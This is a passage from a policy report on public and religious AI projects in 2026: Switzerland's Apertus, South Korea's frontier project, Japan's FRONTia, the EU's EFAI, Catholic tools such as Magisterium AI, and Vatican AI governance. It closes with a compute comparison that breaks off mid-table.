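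Thierer would address the risks of AI through rules that apply to everyone, and would share its wealth through broad taxes. This is a good answer to Sanders, because a government can tax an AI company's profits without choosing its directors. It is less persuasive against a small non-voting government stake, which would not require officials to choose technical approaches. Taxes also do not settle who should decide whether to release a dangerous model. General rules could settle that, but only by giving some official the power to stop a release, which is part of what supporters of nationalisation want.

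### Whether any company became state-run

None of these events made a company state-run. The Fable 5 order gave the US government temporary control of one release, and the Pentagon decided which models its contractors could use. Anthropic kept its own goals and staff and continued to choose what to train. No government stake in the leading labs took effect, so they did not become state-backed through public shareholdings either.

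The 2024 prediction of soft nationalisation has held up well so far. The government used contracts, procurement law, export controls and informal pressure, and did not merge the labs. But the idea is so broad that almost any new rule for AI companies could count as evidence for it. Government control also did not grow steadily. The June order rejected licensing, a California court ruled against the Pentagon, and the September accord left enforcement to the companies.

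## Public frontier projects in Switzerland, South Korea, Japan and the European Union

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Some of those countries already had public AI projects, and several announced larger ones before the end of the year. Switzerland's Apertus is the best documented of these projects, though its developers never expected it to match the leading commercial models.

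### Apertus

The two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* reports that the training data covers more than 1,000 languages.

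The larger version took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, based on a direct count of the operations. That is about 16 times as much as BLOOM and below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia processors on Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. At 30–40% utilisation, the run would have taken 4 to 6 million GPU-hours.

That was not enough to reach the frontier. In the developers' own tests of general language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus base model averaged 67.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Those two models were about a year old when Apertus was released, and neither had been the strongest available when it came out, so Apertus failed the twelve-month test.

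The Swiss team released Apertus's training data, code and methods along with its parameters, as well as the principles used to shape the model's behaviour. Most open-weight developers publish little beyond the parameters. Outsiders can therefore check whether Apertus's training data contained test questions, which was one of the problems researchers found with Abu Dhabi's K2 Think. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted the Apertus technical report in 2026.

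The team's data rules deal with some of the problems that BigScience left unsolved:

- **Opt-outs.** Many websites have a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. The team applied recent versions of these files to text that others had collected years earlier, so a newspaper that opted out in 2024 also had its older articles removed.
- **Personal data.** Software searched the text for personal details, such as email addresses, and removed them.
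- **Memorisation.** During training, the model skipped a small share of the tokens when it learned to predict the next one. This makes it harder for the model to recite a long passage word for word.
- **Later deletion requests.** The developers offer a filter that blocks personal information people have asked them to delete, and advise users to update it every six months.

The filter can block details that a trained model has already learned, but only if users install it, and the developers can't force them to.

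The Swiss AI Initiative has also become more careful in what it says about these rules. In June 2026, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, on the initiative's website, described Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements" and claimed that the model prevents memorisation. By October, the passage no longer mentioned the Act and referred only to techniques for preventing memorisation. The new wording is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that Apertus breaks the law.

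*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads of Apertus within a year and about 70 deployments, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limited its ability to compete. The deployments are better evidence of use than the downloads, because one person may download several versions and abandon them all. Some organizations use Apertus for jobs that don't need the best model in the world. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to an outside company, and a newsroom in Basel runs it on its own machines to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

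Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It accepts text, images and audio, and can process 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Version 2.0 is in training and due in early 2027. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with Martin Jaggi, said at a conference in Zurich that it would be the largest model the team could train on its own infrastructure (reported in Blick's *Apertus 2.0*). The developers want it to be much better at programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks while costing about the same to run.

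The size of the Alps supercomputer limits what the team can do. It has a little over 10,000 processors of the type used for the first version, and other scientists need them too. If the team had all of them for three months, at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That would be five times the compute of the first version but less than a third of California's threshold.

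Earlier public models also lacked feedback from users, a weakness the project has partly addressed. Since September, customers of the Swiss software company Proton have been able to choose Apertus in its AI assistant, Lumo, and those who explicitly consent share anonymised chats with the researchers. This will probably produce far less data than a commercial lab collects, and people who volunteer their chats may not be typical users.

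### Why governments raised their ambitions

South Korea's second vice-minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, traced the change in his country to Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026. He said the government and Korean companies agreed that competition over advanced models had since entered a completely different phase (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Foreign rivals were working on a scale that Korea's existing programme could not match.

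The Fable 5 order in June raised a separate worry, that allies might lose access to the best models altogether. Within days, Anton Leicht (2026), who writes about AI policy and middle powers, argued in *The Moonshot* that US officials had been trying to solve a domestic cybersecurity problem and had chosen export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, the officials had not seriously considered how the order would affect allies. He thought that foreigners who protested or tried to negotiate as though the order were aimed at them had misunderstood it. If he is right, allies would find it hard to prevent a repeat, because a government has little to bargain with when the harm to it is accidental.

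European and Swiss leaders began to argue for building their own systems because they could lose access to foreign technology. Schlag told his audience in Zurich that access to foreign AI was not guaranteed, and Blick cited the June shutdown as the best-known example. In December Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. She wanted Europe to invest where dependence was most dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

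The order did not start these programmes, however. South Korea began its national contest in 2025, and the European Commission launched a competition to fund a frontier model in February 2026, four months before the shutdown. Ryu publicly attributed the larger Korean project to the scale of competition, not to the loss of Fable 5. The order probably made existing plans easier to justify, but there is less evidence that it caused them.

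Leicht drew a more radical conclusion than most officials did. His argument runs as follows:

1. The best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else.
2. The US government increasingly controls access to those systems, and its decisions are too erratic for any ally to rely on.
3. A country without a frontier system of its own will therefore be at the mercy of those who have one.
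4. Such a country has to build its own, whatever the cost, and has to use methods that are already known to work.

He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". That would include a small national model or a research programme aimed at finding a cheaper route to advanced AI.

Leicht describes himself as sceptical of such a project and still thinks that allies would do best to negotiate reliable access to American models and make themselves useful to the American industry. He writes that readers can take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is absurd. He rules out a middle course, in which governments claim to be pursuing independence at the frontier without paying for it.

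### South Korea's contest and its frontier company

In 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams for an elimination contest. It gave them access to processors and data, and planned to judge their models about every six months and drop the weakest. Its target was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

The contest also tested whether teams had built their own models. Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company, had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry eliminated its team in January 2026. NC AI, an offshoot of a games company, was also eliminated. By October three teams were in the third stage, and the ministry was due to pick two finalists by the end of the year. Each finalist would get 1,000 processors throughout 2027.

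This kind of contest gives companies a strong reason to work hard, and the government doesn't have to guess the winner at the start. But each team has to train its own model, so scarce processors are divided among several similar efforts. Ryu admitted that elimination had also stigmatized companies and caused public controversy. He said the ministry had known of this risk but had seen no other way to make limited resources go far enough.

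On 2 October he announced a second frontier project, which would take the opposite approach and pool resources. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in it starting in 2027, with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for training data. The companies involved would have to match the public investment with private money.

The planned spending comes to 390 million won, or about $290,000, per processor. That is roughly seven times the price per chip assumed earlier for a secret American training run, so the budget probably also covers servers and networking, and perhaps a data centre and electricity. Even if the new processors were no faster than the previous generation, 10,000 of them could reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four months.

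The South Korean government wants to buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public can benefit from any profits. It may do this through a special purpose company set up for this project, with the country's top model developers taking part. If private investors matched the government's money on equal terms, the company would have 9.4 trillion won and the state would own half. Whether the project was state-backed or state-run would then depend on how the government used its shares.

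Ryu said the companies in the contest had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require such a project. The companies know the technical demands better than most officials, but they would also probably receive the investment. Their advice shows that the industry supports the plan, though it is weaker evidence that one pooled effort would do better than two well-funded rivals.

The project is not fully centralised. The contest will continue, with more emphasis on industry-specific models, and its two finalists may join the frontier project or keep developing their own models. If both joined, though, South Korea would have moved most of its public support for general-purpose AI into one company within about two years.

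When Ryu spoke, the ministry had not settled the project's structure, chosen the lead companies or decided how start-ups could take part. It planned to publish an outline of the application criteria later in October. It had also not said who would decide whether to release a model, or whether the public could download it. The ministry wants the project to compete with leading Chinese open-weight models and also serve "national security needs", but a model built for security work might be too sensitive to publish.

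### Japan's FRONTia

The Japanese project, FRONTia, is much harder to assess. In July, *Nvidia is building the world's first 'national AI'* (Cawley, 2026) presented it as a possible next step in global AI development and linked it to Japan's hopes for a new industrial revolution. "National AI" could mean that Nvidia sells processors to a Japanese developer, adapts one of its own models for Japan, or helps to design and train a new one.

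The state's degree of control would depend on what Nvidia supplied. A Japanese company with Nvidia processors could decide for itself what to train, but one that adapted an Nvidia model would depend on Nvidia for the next version unless it learned to build its own. It is unclear what role Nvidia will have, who will own the finished model and how much, if anything, the government will contribute, so it would be premature to call FRONTia state-run or state-backed.

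Japan had a plan to subsidise a national developer before FRONTia appeared. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government intended to provide about 1 trillion yen over five years to a new company formed by SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and others. The company would aim to build a model with a trillion parameters. FRONTia may have grown out of this plan.

### What the European Union pays for

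The European Union is funding computing centres, a competition for a frontier model and a new research laboratory. These are separate programmes, although politicians tend to present them as a single push for sovereignty.

The computing centres are the largest commitment. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres where companies, universities and public agencies could train and run models. Up to four could each receive as much as €500 million from the EU, with member states also contributing, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. They would join 19 existing, smaller "AI factories". The new centres would give Europe a great deal more computing power, but they would not decide what to train.

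The Frontier AI Grand Challenge comes closest to a conventional frontier project. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's joint supercomputing body, announced that the Commission launched it on 13 February 2026 to fund one project that would train a general-purpose frontier model. Unlike South Korea, which supported several teams and eliminated them one by one, the Commission planned to choose a single winner at the start. This concentrates the available computing time but leaves no backup project if the judges choose badly.

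The third programme, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), attracted more attention because heads of government launched it in person in Paris on 2 December. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it with support from the Commission. The Élysée's official English release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university.

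Most of this research would go beyond large language models. The founders mention models of the physical world, new machine learning methods, simulation, and tools to speed up science. A model of the physical world might predict what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out, whereas a language model predicts text. A laboratory could succeed in this research without producing a competitor to Claude or ChatGPT.

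### How the European laboratory would work

The plan separates the public computers from the research. The seven states would form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which EU countries can own and run digital projects together. The consortium would gather computing time from its members and from European machines. It would also be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit company that would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

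An advisory committee would help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for sharing out public resources. Libnanews reports that the researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. Members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network in Germany and the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski.

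In early December, hardly any of this existed yet:

| Part of EFAI | Status in December 2026 | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| €800 million over five years from private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits | Pledged | Each company's share, and how much is cash |
| 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | Under study by the seven states | The machines, the sites and each country's share |
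| Consortium of states | In preparation; needs national procedures and EU approval | Its final membership and voting rules |
| Non-profit laboratory | In preparation; operations due to begin in the second quarter of 2027 | Its director and first programmes |
| Advisory committee | First members named | How much weight its advice will carry |
| Open science | A stated aim | Licences for results, models and parameters |

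The private partners' €800 million averages €160 million a year, and part of it will come as computing time and engineering help. The official total of "more than 1bn EUR" probably leaves out some or all of the public computing time, or includes money that the founders have not itemised. If the remaining €200 million or so represented all 500 million public GPU-hours, the states would be valuing each hour at about €0.40, a fraction of what cloud companies charge.

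According to the official release, the countries "are also planning" to provide the GPU-hours, but the Polish account in Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI* describes the governments as still analysing the possibility. The scale of the research depends on these hours. A hundred million GPU-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, which is slightly more than South Korea wants to buy and nearly half the capacity of Jupiter, the EU-funded supercomputer in Germany.

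But South Korea would be better able to train a very large model, because it could put its 10,000 processors in one place and use them all for the same run. The European hours may come from machines in several countries, and 1,000 processors at each of ten sites can't easily train one model together because they would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. The laboratory would also have many projects competing for time. These limits matter less for the exploratory research that EFAI has in mind than they would for a frontier language model.

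### Who would decide

| Project | Training | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 2.0 | The Swiss universities and CSCS | The same institutions, which have released earlier versions openly | Anyone who downloads it, under an open licence |
| Korean frontier project | Probably the companies taking part, within goals agreed with the ministry | Not settled | Not settled; the ministry mentions national security |
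| EFAI | The laboratory | The laboratory, under licences not yet written | Depends on those licences |

The Swiss arrangement is the simplest, because the people who train the model, Apertus, also release it and then give up control over its use. More than ten hosting companies offer Apertus, and they can still set conditions for their own customers.

EFAI's laboratory would choose its own projects, which makes it look like an institution-run project, but a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, and this one would also supply most of the computers. A government that disliked the laboratory's choices could try to persuade the other members to replace the laboratory's leaders, or it could offer fewer GPU-hours the following year. The voting rules will determine whether France and Germany can replace the leaders over the objections of smaller members. The seven states could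 give each country one vote, as CERN does, or weight votes by contribution, as Intelsat did.

The private partners may also have influence. AMD competes with Nvidia and would benefit if European researchers wrote software for AMD processors. Its engineers could steer the laboratory towards AMD's machines without a formal vote. The founders also want the research to lead to new companies, and a researcher who plans to start one has a reason to keep valuable results private. This conflict with open science will have to be settled in the licences.

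### Whether middle powers can reach the frontier

Leicht thinks willing governments could probably find enough energy, talent and money for a frontier project, and perhaps even the chips, but he doubts that any of them could do it alone. Even companies close to the frontier have struggled to make second place profitable, and he cites Elon Musk's xAI, which rents computing power to Anthropic. Taxpayers would therefore have to pay much of the cost, and the United States might use trade or military cooperation to put pressure on the project.

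Leicht proposes a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Its greatest weakness would be defection. The United States could persuade one member to leave by offering it new data centres and an exemption from export controls, and the others would lose what it had promised to contribute. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance so that leaving would be expensive.

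None of the projects announced in 2026 resembles this. South Korea is acting on its own, and EFAI's members have yet to promise their computing time. The nearest thing to a wider coalition is an agreement that lets Canadian researchers and start-ups use Jupiter and other EU-funded supercomputers. Loupia (2026) notes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Canada and Europe together still fall far short of the giant computing centres in the United States.

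The projects also depend on American hardware. Apertus runs on Nvidia processors, South Korea plans to buy 10,000 more, and AMD is one of EFAI's founding partners. Germany announced its own arrangement with Nvidia on 19 October, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as sensible but no substitute for European control of hardware and software.

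Owning American chips is still safer than renting an American model. The United States could turn off Fable 5 in a day, but processors already in a Korean data centre would keep working if it banned further exports. Their owners would have a few years before the chips became too outdated. Some middle powers could also retaliate, since the Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking equipment and Korean companies make much of the memory that AI processors need.

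Glauner and colleagues think Europe's best chance of catching up is in specific applications. EFAI has the longer-term aim of finding new kinds of AI, which could be useful if language models stop improving or prove poor at dealing with the physical world. Months before the launch, Leicht had criticised this sort of policy, accusing European institutions of turning lofty ambitions into underfunded basic research that would produce results only after the United States had deployed superintelligence. Whether EFAI is a sensible project therefore depends heavily on how soon one expects superintelligence. A laboratory that opens in mid-2027 has little to offer if the decisive systems arrive in 2028, but it could be valuable if they take another fifteen years.

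How much a public model needs to match the frontier also depends on its use. Ticino's translators lose little by using an older kind of model, and they gain privacy. But if a government defends its networks with a weaker model than an attacker's, the attacker may find weaknesses that the government misses. Leicht's argument is therefore much stronger for cyber defence than for most public services.

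South Korea has the best chance of reaching the frontier as the twelve-month test defines it. Its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which were up to nine months behind the American leaders in late 2026. Chinese developers have stayed that close despite US limits on their access to chips, so a country doesn't need the largest supply of chips to follow that closely. But China has several large companies that can each train such models, and far more AI researchers than South Korea.

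Korean companies can also download Chinese open-weight models for free, and neither Beijing nor Washington could switch off copies running on Korean machines. Spending 4.7 trillion won to match those models makes sense mainly as insurance, in case Chinese labs stop publishing their best work or their models contain hidden flaws that Korean security agencies cannot find. Building its own model would also help South Korea keep skilled researchers in the country. Leicht would not call the result sovereign, since the United States would still own better systems, but South Korea would no longer need anyone's permission to use a model close to the frontier.

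## Religious institutions and their AI systems

Some people who build AI for religious communities share governments' dislike of depending on a few American companies. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes software for Catholics, warned in a London lecture in December 2025 that people could become "digital serfs" of the firms that own the largest models. But there is no public evidence that any religious body is training a frontier model.

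The evidence is clearest for the Catholic Church. ZENIT's *The Vatican Will Issue Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Church was not trying to compete with technology companies in developing AI. Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (April 2026) found no public evidence of the "truth engine" that some people online had speculated the Vatican might build to authenticate information. The evidence is less clear for Muslim, Jewish, Buddhist and other Christian institutions, which may have built smaller systems, though any of them would find it difficult to hide a frontier training run.

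### A chatbot with a library

Longbeard launched Magisterium AI, which answers questions about Catholic teaching, in July 2023. Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* reported in May 2026 that the system relies on Google's and OpenAI's existing models, Gemini and GPT, and that Longbeard had "trained" it on more than 32,000 Catholic texts. "Trained" is misleading. Sanders describes a system that consults a database of documents, and *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) calls it a "compound AI system" that combines several AI technologies with a large collection of Catholic texts.

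Systems of this kind usually work in three steps:

1. Software divides the documents into passages and gives each one a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning.
3. A general-purpose model receives the question together with those passages and writes an answer that cites them.

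Longbeard can add a new papal document to its library without a training run, because the library is separate from the model's parameters. Users can also open the cited text to check an answer. But the model that writes the answer still has everything it learned from its training data. Sanders criticises commercial models for absorbing conspiracy theories and moral relativism from the internet, yet Magisterium AI depends on such models.

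Training a model on religious texts wouldn't necessarily make it more reliable. The developer pleyva2004 fine-tuned a small open-weight model, *scholastic-llm SFT-v2*, to imitate the language and citation style of scholastic theology, the tradition of medieval thinkers such as Thomas Aquinas. Its download page warns that it is not a reliable source of Catholic doctrine. The model is a personal experiment with no church behind it, but it illustrates how a model can learn the way theologians cite sources without learning which sources exist.

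A system that draws on a library of documents can still give wrong answers if the software finds the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one. Documents can also disagree, despite Sanders's claim that the Church's data "does not contradict itself". In 2018, for example, Pope Francis changed the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, to declare the death penalty inadmissible. Earlier editions had allowed it in rare cases, so a system that retrieved only an older text could quote it accurately and still misstate current teaching.

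### Who checks the doctrine

Longbeard owns Magisterium AI and decides how it works. In August 2023 Philip Larrey, a priest who taught philosophy at the Pontifical Lateran University, told Religion News Service that he chaired the product's advisory board. He said the system used only official Church documents and was "never going to give you a wrong or false answer". Sanders is more cautious and tells users never to take an AI's word "on faith alone".

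It is unclear whether the advisory board still exists, whether it could stop Longbeard from releasing a new version, or whether any bishop or Vatican office reviews the answers. Larrey described the system's sources as a narrow collection of official texts, but by December 2025 Sanders was describing them as "magisterial and theological" documents, a wider category. A council's decree carries more authority in the Church than a theologian's book, so somebody has to decide how much weight the system gives each.

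Longbeard's closest institutional partner is the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Together they run a digitisation centre where robotic scanners turn the pages of old books and manuscripts, and Longbeard's Vulgate software converts the images into searchable text. The university also hosts the annual Builders AI Forum. The university's *Building Catholic AI* (2025) invited companies, venture capitalists and researchers to that year's forum, which Longbeard sponsored, according to Catholic News Agency (2025). These links give Longbeard access to texts and standing among Catholics, but there is no sign that they give the university control over the company's products. Magisterium AI is therefore a commercial product for a religious audience and falls outside the definition of an institution-run project.

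Church leaders may not approve of every use of such a product. Ang quotes Longbeard's stated aim of helping priests enrich their homilies, the sermons they give at Mass. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV told priests in Rome not to use AI to write homilies, because AI "will never be able to share faith". A priest could use Magisterium AI for research and still follow the pope's instruction by writing the homily himself, but Longbeard can't ensure that he does.

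The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported Longbeard's claim that the system has up to 100,000 monthly users. Other developers can build on it, and the prayer app Hallow uses it to answer questions about the faith.

### Ephrem

Within three weeks of the launch, users were asking Magisterium AI about their own moral and personal problems, which Longbeard had not designed it for. This led Sanders to start work on Ephrem, a small language model due in 2027. It is meant to suggest prayers, readings and saints that suit a person's situation.

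Ephrem would run on a computer in the user's home and keep the household's emails, calendar, and health and financial records there. If a question was too hard for Ephrem, it would remove identifying details and send the question to a larger commercial model. It would then compare the answer with Catholic teaching and flag any conflict before showing the answer to the user.

Both safeguards have limits. A detailed account of a marriage or an illness can identify someone even without a name. And when Ephrem, a small model, checks a reply, it will be judging the work of a much stronger model in a case it has already found too difficult. Ephrem might recognise an argument for euthanasia but miss a factual mistake in the medical advice.

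Sanders argues that the Church can compete because a small amount of consistent, well-reasoned text is more useful for training than the whole internet. Good data does help, but 32,000 documents averaging 50,000 tokens each, about the length of a short book, would contain only 1.6 billion tokens. Apertus was trained on more than 9,000 times as much. Longbeard will probably have to adapt someone else's model or add a great deal of secular text. Ephrem's design assumes that other companies will keep supplying the strongest models, so it is not an attempt to reach the frontier.

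### How the Vatican governs its own use of AI

The Vatican has two legal bodies, each with its own arrangements for AI. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, with departments called dicasteries. Vatican City State, run by the Governorate, is the small territory that guarantees the Holy See's independence.

The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2025. These guidelines bind the Governorate, its staff and suppliers, and the city state's courts, but do not list the Holy See's departments among the bodies they cover. They apply to research and development as well as use, so the Governorate would have to follow them if it trained a model.

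Vatican City's AI guidelines ban systems that manipulate people subliminally in ways likely to harm them, discriminate against them or shut out people with disabilities. They also ban systems whose purposes conflict with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Church. Creators must label AI-generated content, and the Governorate owns the rights to anything made with AI on its territory. Judges may use AI to organise their work and search case law, but only a judge may interpret the law, weigh evidence or decide a case. Officials must report on the likely effects before the Governorate introduces AI into an administrative procedure, and again six months afterwards.

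The guidelines created a commission to draft more detailed laws and oversee their application. Sister Raffaella Petrini, president of the Governorate of Vatican City State, chose its members, according to the Governorate's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

The wider Church had no equivalent until Pope Leo approved a second commission in May 2026. *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026) set out its membership and duties. Cardinal Michael Czerny then headed the department for human development, which coordinates the commission in its first year. He still leads the work as the department's emeritus head.

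| | Vatican City State commission | Commission across Vatican departments |
|---|---|---|
| In place since | 2025 | May 2026 |
| Members | Two legal officials, two technology officials and one security official; the secretary general chairs | Representatives of four departments and three papal academies |
| Who chooses them | The Governorate's president, for three years | The head of each member body |
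| Main work | Drafts rules, gives opinions on proposed systems, reports every six months | Shares information and coordinates projects and policies |
| Outside members | None | None required |

Neither commission has explicit power to stop a project. The Vatican City body gives opinions on proposed systems and reports risks, but its members are officials of the administration they monitor, and the guidelines don't require it to publish its reports. The newer body has a weaker mandate. *Pope Leo launches an AI commission* (Gioino, 2026) called it less a regulator than a way to give the Church a more organised voice.

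The Holy See was still far from having common AI rules at the end of the year. ZENIT announced guidelines for all Vatican offices in its headline, but the official account of the first meeting, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), said only that the first steps "could include" them. On 3 December, Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI*, quoted Czerny as saying that norms and guidelines "need to be implemented", which suggests that they were not yet in force.

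### What "Magnifica Humanitas" asks of builders

Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching, and this one is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was due to appear with him at the launch.

The letter asks people to direct new technology towards the common good and to keep it tied to ethics and responsibility. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) quotes his warning that technology without ethics and responsibility would make life-and-death decisions "more rapid and impersonal" and make force seem an easy option. Czerny, who has similar concerns, told Shiner that a human must remain responsible for any lethal decision and that countries should avoid racing to develop AI weapons.

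The encyclical also encourages builders. Shiner reports that Leo compares the internet to a new continent ripe for evangelisation, which gives Catholic developers a religious reason to make digital tools. Leo had already addressed such developers in November 2025, in a message published by the Holy See Press Office as *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the "Builders AI Forum"* (2025). In it, he thanks those whose research, business and pastoral work keeps technology oriented towards human dignity. Sanders quotes the message's line that every design choice "expresses a vision of humanity".

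That puts responsibility on developers as well as users. A company that designs a chatbot to keep lonely people talking has made a moral choice, even if every answer is harmless. Sanders says he designed Magisterium AI instead to give people an answer so that they can leave the screen. But companies have no legal duty to follow the pope's teaching, and those that earn more from longer conversations have a financial reason to ignore it.

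### If a church built a large model

A church with its own large model would make some decisions differently from a commercial lab, starting with the model's values. A lab writes its own principles and can rewrite them, but a Catholic developer would start from published Church teaching, so outsiders could compare the model's answers with texts that its developers didn't write. The Church also has a department that rules on disputes about doctrine. Many religions have no such central authority. Two rabbis or two Muslim jurists may reach different rulings that their communities both accept as legitimate, so a developer would have to choose between them or train the model to present both.

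Doctrine would settle some questions about a frontier model, such as whether it may help a murderer, but would leave many others open, such as how many failed safety tests should delay a release. A general-purpose model would also have users outside the faith. If a nurse asked about contraceptive doses, the model could answer as a medical reference would, add the Church's objection, or refuse. A purely medical answer might offend Church members, while a refusal would make the model less useful in a hospital.

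Donors could have more influence than their formal role suggests. Few religious bodies could easily afford frontier training, so a handful of rich donors, or a technology company offering free computing time, might pay for most of it. They would have no votes, but they could attach conditions or refuse to fund the next model, so a bishop who wanted to delay a release might have to persuade them first.

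A church's leaders don't answer to shareholders or voters, so neither group could pressure them to continue a dangerous AI project. But if the leaders wanted to continue, few people could stop them. This problem is greatest in the Catholic Church, where cardinals elect the pope but cannot dismiss him, and canon law, the Church's legal code, gives no court the power to judge him. Advisers could object and members could leave or stop donating, but none could halt a training run. A binding safety board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a US government project would work only as long as the pope chose to respect it.

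The Church's worldwide membership would help with languages and local knowledge. Longbeard says people in more than 165 countries use Magisterium AI, and a larger project could ask local churches to test its answers. But in a country that persecutes believers, users could be at risk if the wrong people obtained records of their questions about converting or a crisis of faith.

No church could easily avoid national control over the computers used to train its model. Vatican City covers less than half a square kilometre, so the Holy See would probably have to train a large model in another country, under that country's laws and with chips that the United States might refuse to export. It would also need the kind of data centre that Czerny, in his interview with Shiner, criticised for its "devastating" effect on the local environment. If the Holy See published the model's parameters, dioceses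 could run it on their own machines, outside the control of any one government.

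## Aims, money and computing power compared with commercial labs

A church that wanted to train a large model would probably have to rent the computers. Governments can buy their own, but none is known to have spent as much on a single general-purpose model as the leading companies do. Anthropic's spending became public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a stock market listing, so it is the easiest commercial lab to compare with the public projects.

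### The projects side by side

Money in the table below is in US dollars, converted roughly where necessary. Computing power is the number of FLOP a project's processors could perform in a year if they ran continuously at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late November 2026. A dash marks a figure that is unknown or cannot be compared.

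| Project | Stated aim | Money committed | FLOP a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, United States | Double scientific productivity within a decade | Over $5 billion from federal agencies | About 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, shared with other work | No frontier model |
| South Korea's frontier project | Compete with leading Chinese open-weight models | $3.5 billion in the proposed 2027 budget | About 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, once the chips arrive | No model yet |
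| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Open research, mostly beyond language models | About $0.9 billion in private pledges over five years | About 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, still under study | No model yet |
| Apertus, Switzerland | An open, multilingual model | — | About 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the whole Alps computer, which other scientists share | — |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Open models for science and general use | — | — | — |
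| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Arabic AI services and data centres | — | About 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup>, much of it promised to customers | — |
| Anthropic | Balance profit with the benefit of humanity | $141 billion raised by June 2026 | — | 65 |

Anthropic's is the only sum in the money column that had already been received. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026) reported that the South Korean money was half of a 9.4 trillion won request for AI spending in 2027, and it needed parliament's approval in December. Part of the European pledge will not be in cash.

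The score column is nearly empty because most of these projects have no finished model to test. The evidence for Apertus and the Shanghai laboratory's Intern-S2 comes mainly from their developers' own tests, and the score of 46 for Abu Dhabi's K2-V2 comes from an older version of the index. South Korea's target is easier to place because the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the country's national contest eliminated the best open-weight model made outside China. If this is right, at least one Korean developer was already fairly strong before the larger project began.

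### What 100 million GPU-hours could train

The 100 million GPU-hours a year that EFAI may receive equal about 11,400 processors running without pause. If each processor peaks at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and achieves 40% of that, the calculation is:

**100 million × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year**

The type of processor affects the answer more than the utilisation does:

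| Peak speed of each processor | 30% use | 40% use | 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
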